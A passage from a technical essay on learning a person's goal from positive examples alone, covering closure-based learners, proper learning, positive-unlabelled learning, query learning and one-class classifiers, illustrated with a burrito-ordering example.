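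If the forbidden filling is also the cheapest, a machine that minimises cost will choose it every time, which is more often than the half of all orders assumed here. Many goals are like this. A person is happy with almost any way of doing a task, has one objection that nobody has mentioned, and can show only examples in which the objection never came up.

The same argument proves the other direction of the theorem. It requires a set of k cases where one hypothesis accepts them all and, for each case, another hypothesis rejects that case and accepts the rest. The largest possible k is called the *one-centred star number*, and Hanneke and colleagues cite a theorem that it equals the VC dimension of the intersection class. Intersecting the hypotheses that each reject one case gives a rule that rejects any chosen group of cases in the set. Conversely, if an intersection of hypotheses rejects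 exactly one case in a set, at least one of those hypotheses must reject that case and accept the others. So if the intersection class has infinite VC dimension, such sets exist in every size, and the construction with the forbidden filling works on each of them.

Finite classes always pass the test, but learning them can take very many examples. Balcan and colleagues study verifiers, which are rules that accept or reject a step-by-step solution to a problem. Their learner sees randomly chosen correct solutions and returns the closure, but it may need examples in proportion to the number of verifiers in the class.

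They also prove that no other learner can avoid this. They divide all possible solutions to one problem into H groups and let each of H verifiers reject exactly one group. If a learner has seen at most H/4 correct solutions and must return a verifier that accepts at least half of the correct ones, there is at least a one-in-three chance that this verifier also accepts some faulty solutions. With a million verifiers, 250,000 correct solutions are therefore not enough to make the result reliable, whereas an ordinary PAC guarantee for a million hypotheses, which tolerates a small error, took 369 labelled examples.

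### Points on a circle

Halfplanes lead to the same difficulty. A *halfplane* is everything on one side of a line. A person's goal is a halfplane if they score burritos on taste and cheapness, and accept a burrito when a weighted sum of its two scores is high enough. Halfplanes are among the easiest classes to learn from labelled examples, with a VC dimension of 3.

For any number of points on a circle, one halfplane contains all of them, and for each point, another halfplane excludes only that point. The one-centred star number is therefore infinite. The intersection class also has infinite VC dimension, because intersecting halfplanes can form a polygon that contains any chosen subset of the points and excludes the rest.

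The closure of a set of examples is their *convex hull*, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. If the good cases lie on a circle, the hull of 100 different examples is a polygon that touches the circle only at its 100 corners, so it excludes every other good case. A learner that accepts more than the hull has to guess where the true line cuts the circle, because any arc between two neighbouring examples could be the part that line cuts off.

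Outside knowledge can make the problem easy. If the learner knows how the person weighs taste against cheapness, it only has to learn the threshold. It can set this to the lowest total score among the examples, and about 60 examples are enough for ε = δ = 0.05. But knowing only that both qualities count in a burrito's favour does not help, because a line with suitable positive weights can still cut off any single point on the lower-left quarter of the circle.

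The next table compares the VC dimension that matters for labelled examples with the one that matters for positive examples alone.

| Hypothesis class | VC dimension | VC dimension of the intersection class |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals on a line | 2 | 2 |
| Boxes with n measurements | 2n | 2n |
| At most one required "yes" among 1,024 yes-or-no attributes | 10 | 1,024 |
| Halfplanes | 3 | Infinite |
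| Everything, or everything except one of infinitely many cases | 1 | Infinite |

The third class can be learned from positive examples alone, but this takes many more examples than learning from labelled ones. A bad case that has an attribute shows that the attribute alone does not make a case good, so a few labelled examples can eliminate many candidates. Without bad cases, the learner can rule out a requirement for the attribute only after seeing a good case that lacks it. If only one good case in a thousand lacks it, this typically takes about a thousand examples, and until then the closure keeps a requirement that the person never had.

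### When the rule must belong to the class

A learner is *proper* if the rule it returns always belongs to the hypothesis class, and *improper* if it may return something else. A designer might need a proper learner if the rest of the system can only handle rules of a certain form. In ordinary PAC learning, requiring a proper learner does not change which classes are learnable, since any hypothesis that fits enough labelled examples will do. With positive examples alone, the safe answer is the closure, which may lie outside the class. For example, if the class is halfplanes, the closure of a few points is their convex hull, which is not a halfplane.

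In *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) prove that requiring a learner to be proper can make a learnable class unlearnable. Their example needs only three cases. In burrito terms, suppose a guest accepts either "plain or with nuts" or "plain or with cheese", and every example so far is plain. An improper learner can return "plain only", which is safe. A proper learner has to accept either nuts or cheese. If it chooses wrongly and half of all orders contain the ingredient it chose, its error is at least 50%. More plain burritos don't help it choose, and if it tosses a coin, it still chooses wrongly half the time.

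Natarajan had identified a condition that avoids this problem, namely that the closure of every possible set of positive examples belongs to the class. Together with finite VC dimension, this condition is enough for proper learning. He proved that a proper learner needs the condition if it is allowed no false positives, and conjectured that this is true even if it is allowed a few.

Ben-David and colleagues refuted the conjecture in June 2026 with a class of sets of whole numbers that contains {1}, {2} and every set {1, 2, i} in which i is 3 or more. If the learner has seen many 1s and 2s but nothing else, the true concept must be {1, 2, i} for some i too rare to have appeared. The closure of these examples is {1, 2}, which is not in the class, so Natarajan's condition fails.

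A proper learner that keeps both 1 and 2 must also accept some third number. If it always accepted 3, it would do badly whenever 3 was a common bad case. It can avoid this by picking the third number at random from N possibilities. The distribution of cases does not depend on the pick, so on average the number it wrongly accepts accounts for at most 1/N of all cases. By Markov's inequality, the chance that this share exceeds ε is at most 1/(Nε). With ε = 0.05, choosing among 400 numbers keeps that chance to at most 5%.

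This trick generalizes to a condition called *uniform exterior separability*. For any tolerance η, there must be a list of hypotheses that all fit the examples, such that no case outside the closure belongs to more than a fraction η of them. The list may depend on the examples, but its length may depend only on η. For examples containing only 1s and 2s, the sets {1, 2, 3} to {1, 2, 402} form such a list for η = 1/400, because each number outside the closure belongs to at most one of the 400 sets. The guest with two possible rules fails the condition, because at least half of any list will accept nuts or at least half will accept cheese. A class is properly learnable from positive examples exactly when it meets this condition and has finite VC dimension.

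Because the list has a fixed length, the condition fails for some classes. In one class, each set contains 1, 2 and every number from some starting point upward. After a sample of 1s and 2s, any list of these sets has a highest starting point, and every number beyond it belongs to every set on the list. So no single sample size works for all distributions. A learner can still choose a higher starting point as its sample grows, and its error then shrinks to zero on any one distribution, but it can't tell from the positive examples how many it will need.

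The refutation of Natarajan's conjecture helps only a little with learning goals. The random choice spreads the risk of error but doesn't remove it. The learner still returns a three-member set, and one member is almost certainly wrong. The guarantee is only that this member is probably rare among the cases the learner will meet. A machine that searches for anything its rule accepts may find that member. Natarajan's original condition still applies if the rule must have no false positives. Ben-David and colleagues prove that it also applies to a proper learner that must keep its rule whenever new examples already fit it.

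### Learners without random choices

A learner can sometimes get the randomness it needs from the examples. In the class of sets {1}, {2} and {1, 2, i}, it can count the 1s in its sample and use that count as the third number. If 1s and 2s are both reasonably common, the count varies enough from sample to sample that no particular number comes up often.

This stops working if 2s are rare. Suppose one example in n is a 2, and the learner gets n examples. About 37% of samples then contain exactly one 2. A deterministic learner that always fits every example will return the same set for all of these samples, and the third number in that set may be a common bad case. To succeed, the learner has to return {1} for these samples, which means rejecting an example that the person has confirmed as good. Ben-David and colleagues prove that no deterministic proper learner can learn this class if it must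 always return a rule that fits the examples.

There are other classes that no deterministic learner can learn. Let each concept consist of 1 and one other number, and suppose every example is a 1. Samples of the same size are then identical, so a deterministic learner always names the same second number, and under some distribution that number is wrong and comes up often. A randomised learner succeeds with only nine coin tosses, which choose among 512 numbers, more than the 400 in the earlier calculation.

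Whether a deterministic proper learner exists can even depend on the axioms of mathematics. In November 2026, Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026), in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, described a class of VC dimension 2 for which the standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, neither prove nor disprove that such a learner exists. (Like all results of this kind, it assumes that the axioms are consistent.)

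The class uses a very large set A and a separate infinite list of cases called markers. Each hypothesis accepts either a single case or all of A plus one marker. Two different examples from A show that the concept is A plus some marker, but not which one. The learner must either return a single case, which loses most of the concept, or name a marker. If it can't make random choices, it has to use the examples to choose a marker, and do so without choosing any one marker too often.

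If A is no larger than the set of real numbers, this is possible. The learner treats the examples as real numbers and looks for a fraction that splits them fairly evenly. The fraction and the number of examples below it together determine the marker. If A is large enough, an infinite version of Ramsey's theorem shows that every such scheme fails. For any given sample size, A contains an infinite subset on which the learner either always returns a single case or always names the same marker. A distribution concentrated on that subset then gives the learner a large error.

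The proof takes A to have the infinite size ℵ_ω. ZFC does not settle whether there are more real numbers than this. The learner exists only in mathematical universes where there are, because in the others A is too large. A randomised learner works in every universe that satisfies ZFC.

This result rules out a general test for deterministic learnability based on a dimension like the VC dimension, where a finite set of cases and hypotheses is enough to prove that the dimension is at least a given size. It has no direct consequence for software, because the cases that a digital computer can fully describe form a countable set, meaning one no larger than the set of whole numbers. For countable sets, Ben-David and colleagues prove that a class is learnable exactly when it has finite VC dimension and uniform exterior separability, and contains the closure of each single example.

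### Outside the worst case

The impossibility theorems show that for any learner and any sample size, there is some concept and distribution on which the learner fails, but it may still succeed on ordinary data. Halfplanes can't be learned in the worst case because the good cases can lie on a circle, where the convex hull of those already seen never contains a new one. If the good cases are spread evenly over a square with one corner cut off, the hull gradually fills the region, and the cases it misses lie close to the edge.

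Lee and colleagues list earlier algorithms that learn halfspaces (the higher-dimensional version of halfplanes) and other shapes from positive examples, usually by assuming that the cases follow a Gaussian or uniform distribution. They show that every class of finite VC dimension can be learned under a much weaker assumption if the learner also receives unlabelled cases from a related distribution.

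Prior knowledge about the concept can also help. Gold showed in 1967 that positive examples alone are not enough to exactly identify even regular grammars, which are a simple class. In *Learning from Positive Data*, Muggleton nevertheless proved that a Bayesian learner, which starts with a probability for each hypothesis and updates it as examples arrive, can achieve an arbitrarily low expected error on grammars and logic programs. The expected error is an average over the concepts the learner considered possible, so the learner can still fail on a concept it thought very unlikely.

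The number example from Arbital shows how this works. Suppose the numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19 are random draws from the person's concept. If the concept is "odd numbers up to 100", which has 50 members, the chance of drawing these four in order is (1/50)^4. If it is "primes from 3 to 19", which has seven members, the chance is (1/7)^4, about 2,600 times higher. The learner therefore has strong evidence for the narrower rule without any negative examples, because a broad concept would probably have produced some larger numbers. This reasoning doesn't apply in the worst-case theorems, because they allow the examples to come from any part of the concept. It can also fail if the person chooses examples for convenience instead of at random, and the learner may then settle on a rule that is too narrow.

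Positive examples do little to reveal a single prohibition. With 1,000 fillings and 100 random good examples, "everything except peanuts" explains the data only about 1.1 times as well as "everything", and the same is true for every other filling that has not appeared. If future orders are spread evenly across the fillings, a learner that accepts everything has an error of only 0.1%. This low figure is misleading, because every error involves the forbidden filling. To avoid that filling without rejecting every untried one, the learner needs some idea of what people tend to forbid. A cook who knows that peanut allergies are common can leave peanuts out, even though the earlier meals gave no reason to.

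## What can stand in for negative examples

Good examples rarely reveal a prohibition, and people often have no bad examples to add. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, describe a specialised database of proteins involved in signalling across cell membranes. A biologist asked for proteins that are not involved could only answer "all other proteins". Proteins from a general database are not reliable negatives either, because some of them belong in the specialised one and nobody has noticed yet.

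A learner without negative examples can still use unlabelled cases, or ask the person about cases it chooses. Either method lets it learn some classes that it could not learn from positive examples alone.

### Unlabelled cases

Suppose a kitchen has served 1,000 burritos, and guests could press a button to mark the ones they liked. An unmarked burrito may have been bad, or the guest may have liked it and not pressed the button. Learning from data like this is called *positive-unlabelled learning*.

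Elkan and Noto assume that the marked cases are a random sample of the good ones. In the example, this means that guests mark every good burrito with the same probability, c. The main result then takes three steps:

- Guests mark only good burritos. The probability that they mark a burrito with features x is therefore the probability that such a burrito is good, times the probability that they mark it if it is good.
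- The probability that they mark a good burrito is c, whatever its features. In symbols, P(marked | x) = c · P(good | x).
- Dividing by c gives P(good | x) = P(marked | x) / c.

The learner can estimate P(marked | x) by training an ordinary classifier to tell marked burritos from unmarked ones. In the next table, guests mark a quarter of the good burritos, so c = 0.25. The learner sees how many burritos of each kind the kitchen served and how many the guests marked, but not how many were good.

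| Kind | Served | Good | Marked | Share marked | Share marked ÷ 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 400 | 400 | 100 | 25% | 100% |
| Reheated | 400 | 200 | 50 | 12.5% | 50% |
| Stale | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The last column matches the true share of good burritos of each kind. Even a learner that doesn't know c can rank the three kinds correctly, because dividing by a constant doesn't change their order.

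Turning the ranking into probabilities requires c. Elkan and Noto's preferred estimate is the classifier's average output on marked cases. In the example this is (100 × 0.25 + 50 × 0.125) / 150, or about 0.21, which is too low. Dividing the classifier's output by 0.21 would give fresh burritos a 120% probability of being good. The error arises because the derivation assumes that any case with the same features as a marked case is good, but half of reheated burritos are bad. The classifier's highest output, 0.25, is correct here, but on real data it is a noisy estimate because it depends on a single case.

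The error is small when positive and negative cases hardly overlap. In a simulation with 500 positive and 1,000 negative points, Elkan and Noto labelled a fifth of the positives. Their estimate of that fraction, averaged over 20 labelled points, was 0.1928, close to the true value of 0.2.

They also tested the approach on proteins, with 2,453 from the specialised database as positives and 4,906 from a general one as unlabelled cases. Earlier work had identified 348 of the unlabelled proteins as positives by hand. Their best method counts each unlabelled case partly as a positive and partly as a negative. It would count an unmarked reheated burrito as 43% good, for example, because 150 of the 350 unmarked ones are good. A classifier trained this way reached 95.7% accuracy, compared with 96.0% for one trained on all the correct labels. The test was fairly mild, since treating every unlabelled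 protein as a negative would have mislabelled only 7% of them.

### When people label only the obvious cases

The labelled cases are often not a random sample. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) points out that people may label cases that are easier to obtain or more obviously positive.

Suppose guests still mark a quarter of the good fresh burritos but only one in twenty of the good reheated ones. If 200 of the 400 reheated burritos are good, guests mark 10 of them, which is 2.5% of the 400. Dividing 2.5% by 0.25 gives an estimate that 10% of reheated burritos are good, when the true figure is 50%.

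This mistake makes the machine too cautious, but other biases can make it too permissive. Bekker and Davis (2018) note in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* that an advertisement's position influences whether people click on it. If a more prominent button led guests to mark half of the good reheated burritos, they would mark 100 of the 400, the same share as for fresh ones. The learner would then treat all reheated burritos as good, although 200 are bad.

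The ranking stays correct if people are always more likely to label a good case the less it resembles a bad one. When guests favour the obvious cases, they mark 25% of fresh burritos, 2.5% of reheated ones and no stale ones, which is still the correct order. A machine that only has to pick the best kind would choose fresh burritos. But the marks no longer show how far down the ranking it can safely choose.

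If the designer knows how often people label good cases of each kind, the learner can divide by that kind's rate and recover the right answer. Usually nobody knows these rates. Bekker and colleagues found that allowing for a possible labelling bias improved classifiers even when the form of the bias was unknown. However, according to *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* (2025), existing methods for biased labels must either estimate the labelling rate for each case or make overly restrictive assumptions about labelling. The method it proposes also relies on an assumption about how people label, but a more general one.

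### How many cases are good?

Even if guests mark good burritos completely at random, the data don't show how many burritos were good. In the table, guests marked 150 of 1,000 burritos. Perhaps 600 were good and guests marked a quarter of them, or perhaps only 150 were good and guests marked them all. Both explanations fit the data equally well, as does any number of good burritos in between.

The only limit is that c cannot be below 0.25, because a lower value would mean that more than 100% of fresh burritos are good. The share of good burritos could therefore be anywhere from 15% to 60%, and data from more guests would not narrow this range.

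Bekker and Davis list assumptions that researchers use to settle on one value. The strongest is that good and bad cases never look alike, which is false for reheated burritos. A weaker one is that some recognisable kind of case is entirely good, so the share of that kind that people label equals c. An even weaker one is that the distribution of bad cases is not a mixture that contains the distribution of good cases.

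In the burrito example, both of the weaker assumptions lead to an estimate of 600 good burritos, the highest number the data allow. When the marks are used to learn a goal, this is the least cautious way to read them, because it treats every fresh burrito as good, although the same marks would appear if only a quarter of them were.

The uncertainty also affects testing. If guests choose at random which good burritos to mark, we can estimate the share of good burritos a rule accepts from the share of marked burritos it accepts. But we can't tell from the marks what share of the accepted burritos are good. For a rule that accepts all 800 fresh and reheated burritos, that share is 75% if 600 burritos were good and 19% if only 150 were. Unlabelled data are therefore more useful for estimating a rule's false negatives than its false positives.

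### A reference sample that only roughly matches

The share of good cases matters less if some rule in the class separates good cases from bad ones perfectly. The learner can then look for a rule that accepts all the labelled cases and as few unlabelled cases as possible. Denis showed in 1998 that positive and unlabelled cases are enough to learn every PAC-learnable class, provided the unlabelled cases come from the same distribution as the cases the rule will be used on.

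That condition is often unrealistic. For example, a laboratory may take its examples of disease-causing genes from specialised studies and its unlabelled cases from all known genes. Lee and colleagues, in the work on halfspaces that they first posted in April 2025, require only an imperfect *reference sample*. It has to satisfy the following *smoothness* condition for every set S of cases:

D\*(S) ≤ (1/σ) · D(S)^(1/q)

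Here D\*(S) is the share of cases in use that belong to S, and D(S) is the same share in the reference distribution. The learner knows the constants σ and q, where 0 < σ ≤ 1 and q ≥ 1.

If half of the reference cases come from real use and the other half are arbitrary, a set that makes up 10% of real cases makes up at least 5% of the reference cases. For any set S, D\*(S) ≤ 2 · D(S), so the condition holds with σ = 1/2 and q = 1. A larger q allows the reference sample to underrepresent rare cases more severely. With σ = 1 and q = 2, a set that makes up 1% of the reference cases could make up 10% of real ones.

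Under this condition, every class of finite VC dimension becomes learnable. If the VC dimension is d, the learner needs about (d + ln(1/δ)) / (εσ)^(2q) good examples and the same number of reference cases, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Halfplanes, which cannot be learned from positive examples alone, need about 9,600 of each with the half-and-half reference sample and ε = δ = 0.05. Halving ε multiplies the number by 4 if q is 1 and by 16 if q is 2.

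### Why the learner has to be pessimistic

A common way to use unlabelled cases is to treat them all as negative and choose the rule with the fewest errors. This can fail when the reference sample is imperfect. Suppose a person likes bean burritos and rice burritos but not fish burritos. Real burritos are 35% bean, 15% rice and 50% fish, so rice makes up 30% of the good examples. If someone doubles the reference sample by adding only rice burritos, rice makes up 57.5% of it.

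If the good examples and the reference sample carry equal weight, rejecting rice misclassifies 30% of the good examples, while accepting it misclassifies 57.5% of the reference cases. The learner therefore rejects rice, and more data of the same kind will not correct the mistake.

Lee and colleagues' method requires the rule to accept every good example, so the rule must accept rice. Among the rules that do, the method chooses the one that accepts the smallest share of the reference cases, and that rule rejects fish. They call this approach pessimistic. In effect, it treats a reference case as bad unless the rule has to accept it to fit the good examples.

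One such choice is not always enough. Suppose a guest has one temperature limit, either a minimum or a maximum. The good examples are spread evenly from 50°C to 70°C, and the reference cases from 40°C to 80°C. "At least 50°C" and "at most 70°C" both accept all the good examples and three quarters of the reference cases. If the kitchen serves burritos from 40°C to 70°C and the guest wants at least 50°C, a learner that chooses "at most 70°C" will accept every burrito, including the third that are too cold.

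The learner therefore repeats the process. After choosing "at most 70°C", it discards the hotter reference cases and compares the rules on those that remain. "At most 70°C" accepts all of them, but "at least 50°C" accepts only two thirds, so the learner chooses "at least 50°C" next. The final rule combines both choices and accepts only temperatures from 50°C to 70°C.

This is correct for every burrito the kitchen serves. It would also be correct for a kitchen that serves burritos from 50°C to 80°C to a guest who wants at most 70°C. The two situations produce the same data, so a learner that had to return a single limit would get one of them wrong.

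Lee and colleagues repeat the process 1/(σε)^q times, which is 40 rounds for the half-and-half reference sample and ε = 0.05. Leaving out sampling error and constant factors, the argument that this limits false positives is short:

- No round discards more reference cases than the round before it. The last of the 40 therefore discards at most 1/40 of the sample, or 2.5%.
- The true concept accepts all the good examples, so the learner could have chosen it in the last round. It would have discarded no more than the rule that the learner did choose.
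- At most 2.5% of the reference cases are therefore bad cases that the final rule accepts. By the smoothness condition, such cases make up at most 5% of real use.

### What the reference sample has to contain

The reference sample may contain irrelevant cases, but every kind of case that will come up in use must have some chance of appearing in it. This is because the smoothness condition requires D\*(S) to be zero whenever D(S) is zero.

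When it does, the reference sample can reveal even a single unstated prohibition. Suppose again that a guest refuses one of 1,000 fillings, and that half of all orders contain it. Among 20 unlabelled orders, about ten will contain it, and hardly any other filling will appear twice. Since the refused filling never appears among the good examples, the pessimistic learner rejects it first. But if the reference orders came from a restaurant that does not stock that filling, the learner would accept it and reject some harmless filling instead.

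This is a serious limitation for goals. Records of burritos that kitchens have served contain almost no poisoned ones, so they give the learner little or no reason to exclude poison. A designer could add made-up burritos with unusual ingredients without labeling them. But this covers only the ingredients the designer thinks of, and it dilutes the sample. If q = 1 and the sample is a mixture of real and made-up cases, σ is the fraction that are real. Reducing this fraction from a half to 1% multiplies the number of examples in the formula by 2,500.

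### Asking the person

Using a reference sample means assuming a natural distribution of cases that includes the bad ones. Valiant preferred to avoid this assumption, remarking that it may be reasonable to discuss how the attributes of elephants are distributed, but that one may prefer not to do so for non-elephants. In his 1984 model, which allows no false positives, the learner supplements its good examples with questions instead of a reference sample.

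In May 2026, Hanneke and colleagues gave the first exact description of which classes are learnable in this model. Each case has n yes-or-no attributes, so there are 2^n possible cases, and the number of examples and questions may grow only polynomially with n. Without this limit, the learner could ask about every case. Unlike Valiant, Hanneke and colleagues don't limit computing time, and they let the learner return a rule from outside the class.

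Their condition uses an idea they call *query compression*. A series of questions certifies a set of good examples, however large, if every hypothesis that fits the person's answers accepts all the examples. The learner could then discard the examples and keep only the answers. A class is learnable in Valiant's model exactly when every possible set of good examples has a certifying series whose length is polynomial in n. Each question in the series may depend on the earlier answers.

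For example, if the goal is an interval, the learner can certify 1,000 good numbers by asking about only the smallest and the largest, because any interval that contains both also contains the other 998. The learner already knows the answers to these two questions, which is consistent with intervals being learnable from positive examples alone.

After asking its questions, the learner returns the closure, which has no false positives. A counting argument shows that it also has few false negatives. With 20 attributes, there are 2^21 possible pairs of question and answer, so ten questions can produce about 2^210 records. Each record leads to a single rule, so the learner is in effect choosing from a finite class of at most about 2^210 rules. By the usual formula for finite classes, about 3,000 good examples are enough for ε = δ = 0.05, however complicated the original class is.

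Questions help most when each answer rules out many possibilities. Suppose 1,000 numbered fillings can come with or without sauce. Without sauce, the guest accepts every filling except one. With sauce, the guest accepts that filling and all those with higher numbers. If the good examples all come without sauce, each one rules out only a single filling as the forbidden one. But the learner can ask whether filling 500 is acceptable with sauce, then ask about 250 or 750 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten questions are enough to find the forbidden filling.

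A version of this also works if the numbering has no end. The learner searches only among the numbers in its examples until it knows which two neighbouring ones the forbidden number lies between, and then rejects everything in that gap. Few new cases will fall there, because none of the examples did.

### Halfplanes with a few questions

Halfplanes also become learnable once the learner can ask questions. Hanneke and colleagues show how it can return a triangle instead of the convex hull of the good examples:

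1. Draw the convex hull of the good examples.
2. At one of its corners, extend the two edges that meet there to form a wedge. Close the wedge with a third line, so that the resulting triangle contains the whole hull.
3. Ask the person about the triangle's three corners. If all three are good, the whole triangle is good, because any halfplane that contains the corners also contains everything between them.
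4. If a corner is bad, try the next corner of the hull.

At least one of the triangles always passes. We can move the true boundary line towards the hull, without turning it, until it touches a corner. The wedge at that corner lies entirely on the good side of the line, and so does the triangle inside it.

The triangle accepts most new good cases because triangles are a simple class with a small VC dimension. A convex hull can have any number of corners, so it can fit the examples closely without covering many new cases.

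With more than two measurements, the learner uses higher-dimensional versions of triangles. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to n³, where n is the number of measurements. Improving accuracy by reducing ε to a tenth of its value takes a little over ten times as many good examples but adds only a fixed number of questions. The algorithm can still take a very long time to run, and Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether a fast one exists.

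The person also has to be able to answer the questions. A corner of the triangle may lie far outside the range of the examples and represent, for instance, a burrito with a lower taste score than any kitchen has achieved. The method works only if the learner can ask about such cases. If every attribute is yes-or-no and the learner can ask only about combinations of those attributes, the same kind of rule becomes unlearnable, because a weighted score can exclude any one combination and accept all the rest. As with the single forbidden filling, each "yes" then clears only the combination in the question.

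### What each source costs the person

A person who remembers an objection can state it, so the effort of finding objections matters mainly for ones nobody has thought of. The next table compares the options for a guest with one forbidden filling out of 1,000, when the learner already has 100 good examples. The figures for labelled orders give a 95% chance that the forbidden filling appears at least once.

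| Source | What the person has to do | Cases needed if half of all orders contain the filling | Cases needed if one order in 10,000 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled orders | Judge every order | 5 | About 30,000 |
| Reference sample | Collect orders without judging them | About 20 | More than 30,000 |
| Questions | Judge the fillings the learner asks about | About 450 on average | About 450 on average |

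Labelled orders are the quickest way to find a common problem, but someone has to receive the bad burrito first. That may be acceptable if the burrito has an unpopular filling, but not if it is poisoned. With a reference sample, the person doesn't have to judge anything, but the bad case must still have turned up somewhere.

The number of questions does not depend on how often the forbidden filling occurs. No one has to make a bad burrito either, because the person can judge a description of one. However, the person has to recognise the problem from the description, and a mistaken "yes" does the same damage as a bad case among the good examples.

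Combining two of these sources can take much less work than using either alone. If the forbidden filling is common, the learner can ask about the filling that appears most often in the reference sample but never among the good examples. One question then replaces about 450. If the forbidden filling is too rare to appear in the reference sample, the learner has to ask about the untried fillings one at a time, which is feasible for 1,000 fillings but not for an unlimited range of ingredients.

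## One-class classification: fitting a boundary around the good examples

Many practical systems learn from good examples by drawing a boundary around the region where those examples lie, then accepting whatever falls inside it and flagging the rest as unusual. Such a model is called a *one-class classifier*. It doesn't need a list of candidate rules, a reference sample or a person to answer questions. Engineers use one-class classifiers to detect failing machines or suspicious payments, because normal cases are plentiful and each fault or fraud may be new.

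The tightest box around the examples is a simple one-class classifier. But a single outlier can stretch the box, and the region of good cases may not be box-shaped. The two standard methods allow curved boundaries and can leave some of the examples outside.

### Two objectives

Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (2000), in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, introduced the *one-class support vector machine*. It looks for a small region that a new case from the same distribution will miss only with some chosen probability. The method represents each case x as a point Φ(x) in a space with many dimensions, then separates these points from the origin with a flat surface. A *kernel* measures the similarity of two cases. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = e^(−‖x − y‖²/c), which is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant c controls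 how quickly it falls. With m examples, the learner solves this problem:

minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νm)) · Σ ξᵢ, subject to w·Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

- The vector w gives the direction of the surface, and ρ is a threshold. The classifier accepts a case x if w·Φ(x) ≥ ρ.
- Subtracting ρ favours a high threshold, which pushes the surface away from the origin and shrinks the accepted region.
- The term ½‖w‖² keeps the learner from raising the threshold just by making w longer.
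- Each ξᵢ is the amount by which example i falls short of the threshold. The designer chooses ν, a number between 0 and 1, and a smaller ν makes shortfalls more expensive.

The resulting rule accepts a new case if a weighted sum of its similarities to the examples is high enough.

Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, used a sphere instead of a flat surface. Their method, known as SVDD, solves a similar problem:

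minimise R² + C · Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖Φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Here a is the sphere's centre and R its radius. The R² term keeps the sphere small, ξᵢ is the amount by which an example's squared distance from the centre exceeds R², and C is the weight of the penalty on that excess. With a Gaussian kernel and C = 1/(νm), the two methods accept the same cases.

### What ν controls

Suppose ν = 0.05 and there are 1,000 examples, so νm = 50 and C = 1/50. If 60 examples lie outside the sphere, increasing R² by a tiny amount t adds t to the objective but removes 60t/50 = 1.2t in penalties, so the sphere should grow. If only 40 examples lie on or outside the surface, reducing R² by t subtracts t from the objective and adds at most 40t/50 = 0.8t in penalties, so the sphere should shrink. The best sphere therefore leaves at most 50 examples outside and has at least 50 on or outside its surface.

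Schölkopf and colleagues proved that, for every ν, at most a fraction ν of the examples lie outside the boundary and at least a fraction ν are *support vectors*, the examples that determine the boundary. Under mild conditions, both fractions approach ν as the sample grows. According to *Calibration of One-Class SVM for MV set estimation* (2015), the share of new good cases inside the boundary also approaches 1 − ν, which is 95% here. Small samples can be far from these limits. In one of Schölkopf and colleagues' toy problems with ν = 0.1, only 3% of the examples lay outside, and 24% were support vectors.

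This tolerance helps when some examples are mislabeled. In EnjoySport, a single bad day recorded as good permanently widened the most specific rule. A one-class classifier can leave an isolated bad example outside the boundary, though it may also leave out unusual good ones.

In exchange, the designer gives up the closure's guarantee against false positives. Schölkopf and colleagues' theorems limit how often new cases from the same distribution as the examples fall outside the boundary, but they don't limit how many bad cases fall inside it.

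### Small by which measure?

Many regions contain 95% of the examples. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that the method picks one that is small in the kernel's feature space, so what counts as small depends on the kernel. Choosing a kernel therefore poses the same problem as choosing a description language.

The kernel's width, c, has much the same effect as the richness of a hypothesis class. If c is close to zero, no case is similar to any other, and the accepted region shrinks to the examples themselves. If c is large, the region is smooth and can include wide gaps between examples. In the toy problems, a few stray points in one corner had almost no influence on the boundary at a width of 0.5, but counted as a meaningful part of the data at 0.1.

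The choice of units also matters. If a burrito's description includes its weight and its toxin content, both in grams, ordinary burritos may differ by 50 in weight, while a microgram of toxin changes the description by only a millionth. The classifier will therefore accept the poisoned burrito even though toxin is one of its measurements. A common remedy is to divide each measurement by its spread among the examples, but this fails here because none of the good burritos contain toxin, so the spread is zero.

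### Good examples calibrate only one kind of error

Every one-class classifier has a threshold. A stricter threshold rejects more good cases (false alarms, or false negatives in the terms used so far), and a looser one accepts more bad cases.

The designer can set the false alarm rate using only good examples. She sets aside 1,000 good burritos, scores them for oddity after training and places the threshold so that 50 of them score above it. About 5% of new good burritos will then be false alarms. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes calibration on held-out good data as the standard approach and uses it to set its own method's final threshold.

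The share of bad cases accepted depends on what the bad cases look like. Suppose the oddity scores of good burritos follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose also that the scores of bad burritos follow the same curve, shifted up by 3 for very unusual burritos and by 1 for slightly unusual ones.

| Threshold | Good burritos rejected | Bad burritos accepted, if they average 3 | Bad burritos accepted, if they average 1 |
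|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 25% | 91% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 9% | 74% |
| 0.84 | 20% | 2% | 44% |

The designer can work out the second column from the good examples but can't tell which of the last two applies. The same problem affects the choice of kernel width c. If c is too small, the designer will notice because the classifier rejects many held-out good cases, but if c is too large, the designer can't detect the error from those cases.

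*On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (2010) describes a workaround in which Tax and Duin tuned SVDD with artificial cases, drawn at random and spread evenly over the space of possible cases. The fraction of these that the classifier accepts estimates how much of the space it accepts, which equals its error rate on bad cases only if bad cases are spread evenly too. The method also becomes impractical when each case has many measurements. A region that spans half the range of each of 100 measurements fills about 10^−30 of the space, so random samples would practically never land in it.

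### Letting a network choose the features

A kernel on raw measurements works poorly for photographs, in which a small shift of the camera changes every pixel. *Deep SVDD*, which Ruff and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a neural network to produce better features. *Constrained Adaptive Projection with Pretrained Features for Anomaly Detection* (2021) gives its loss as

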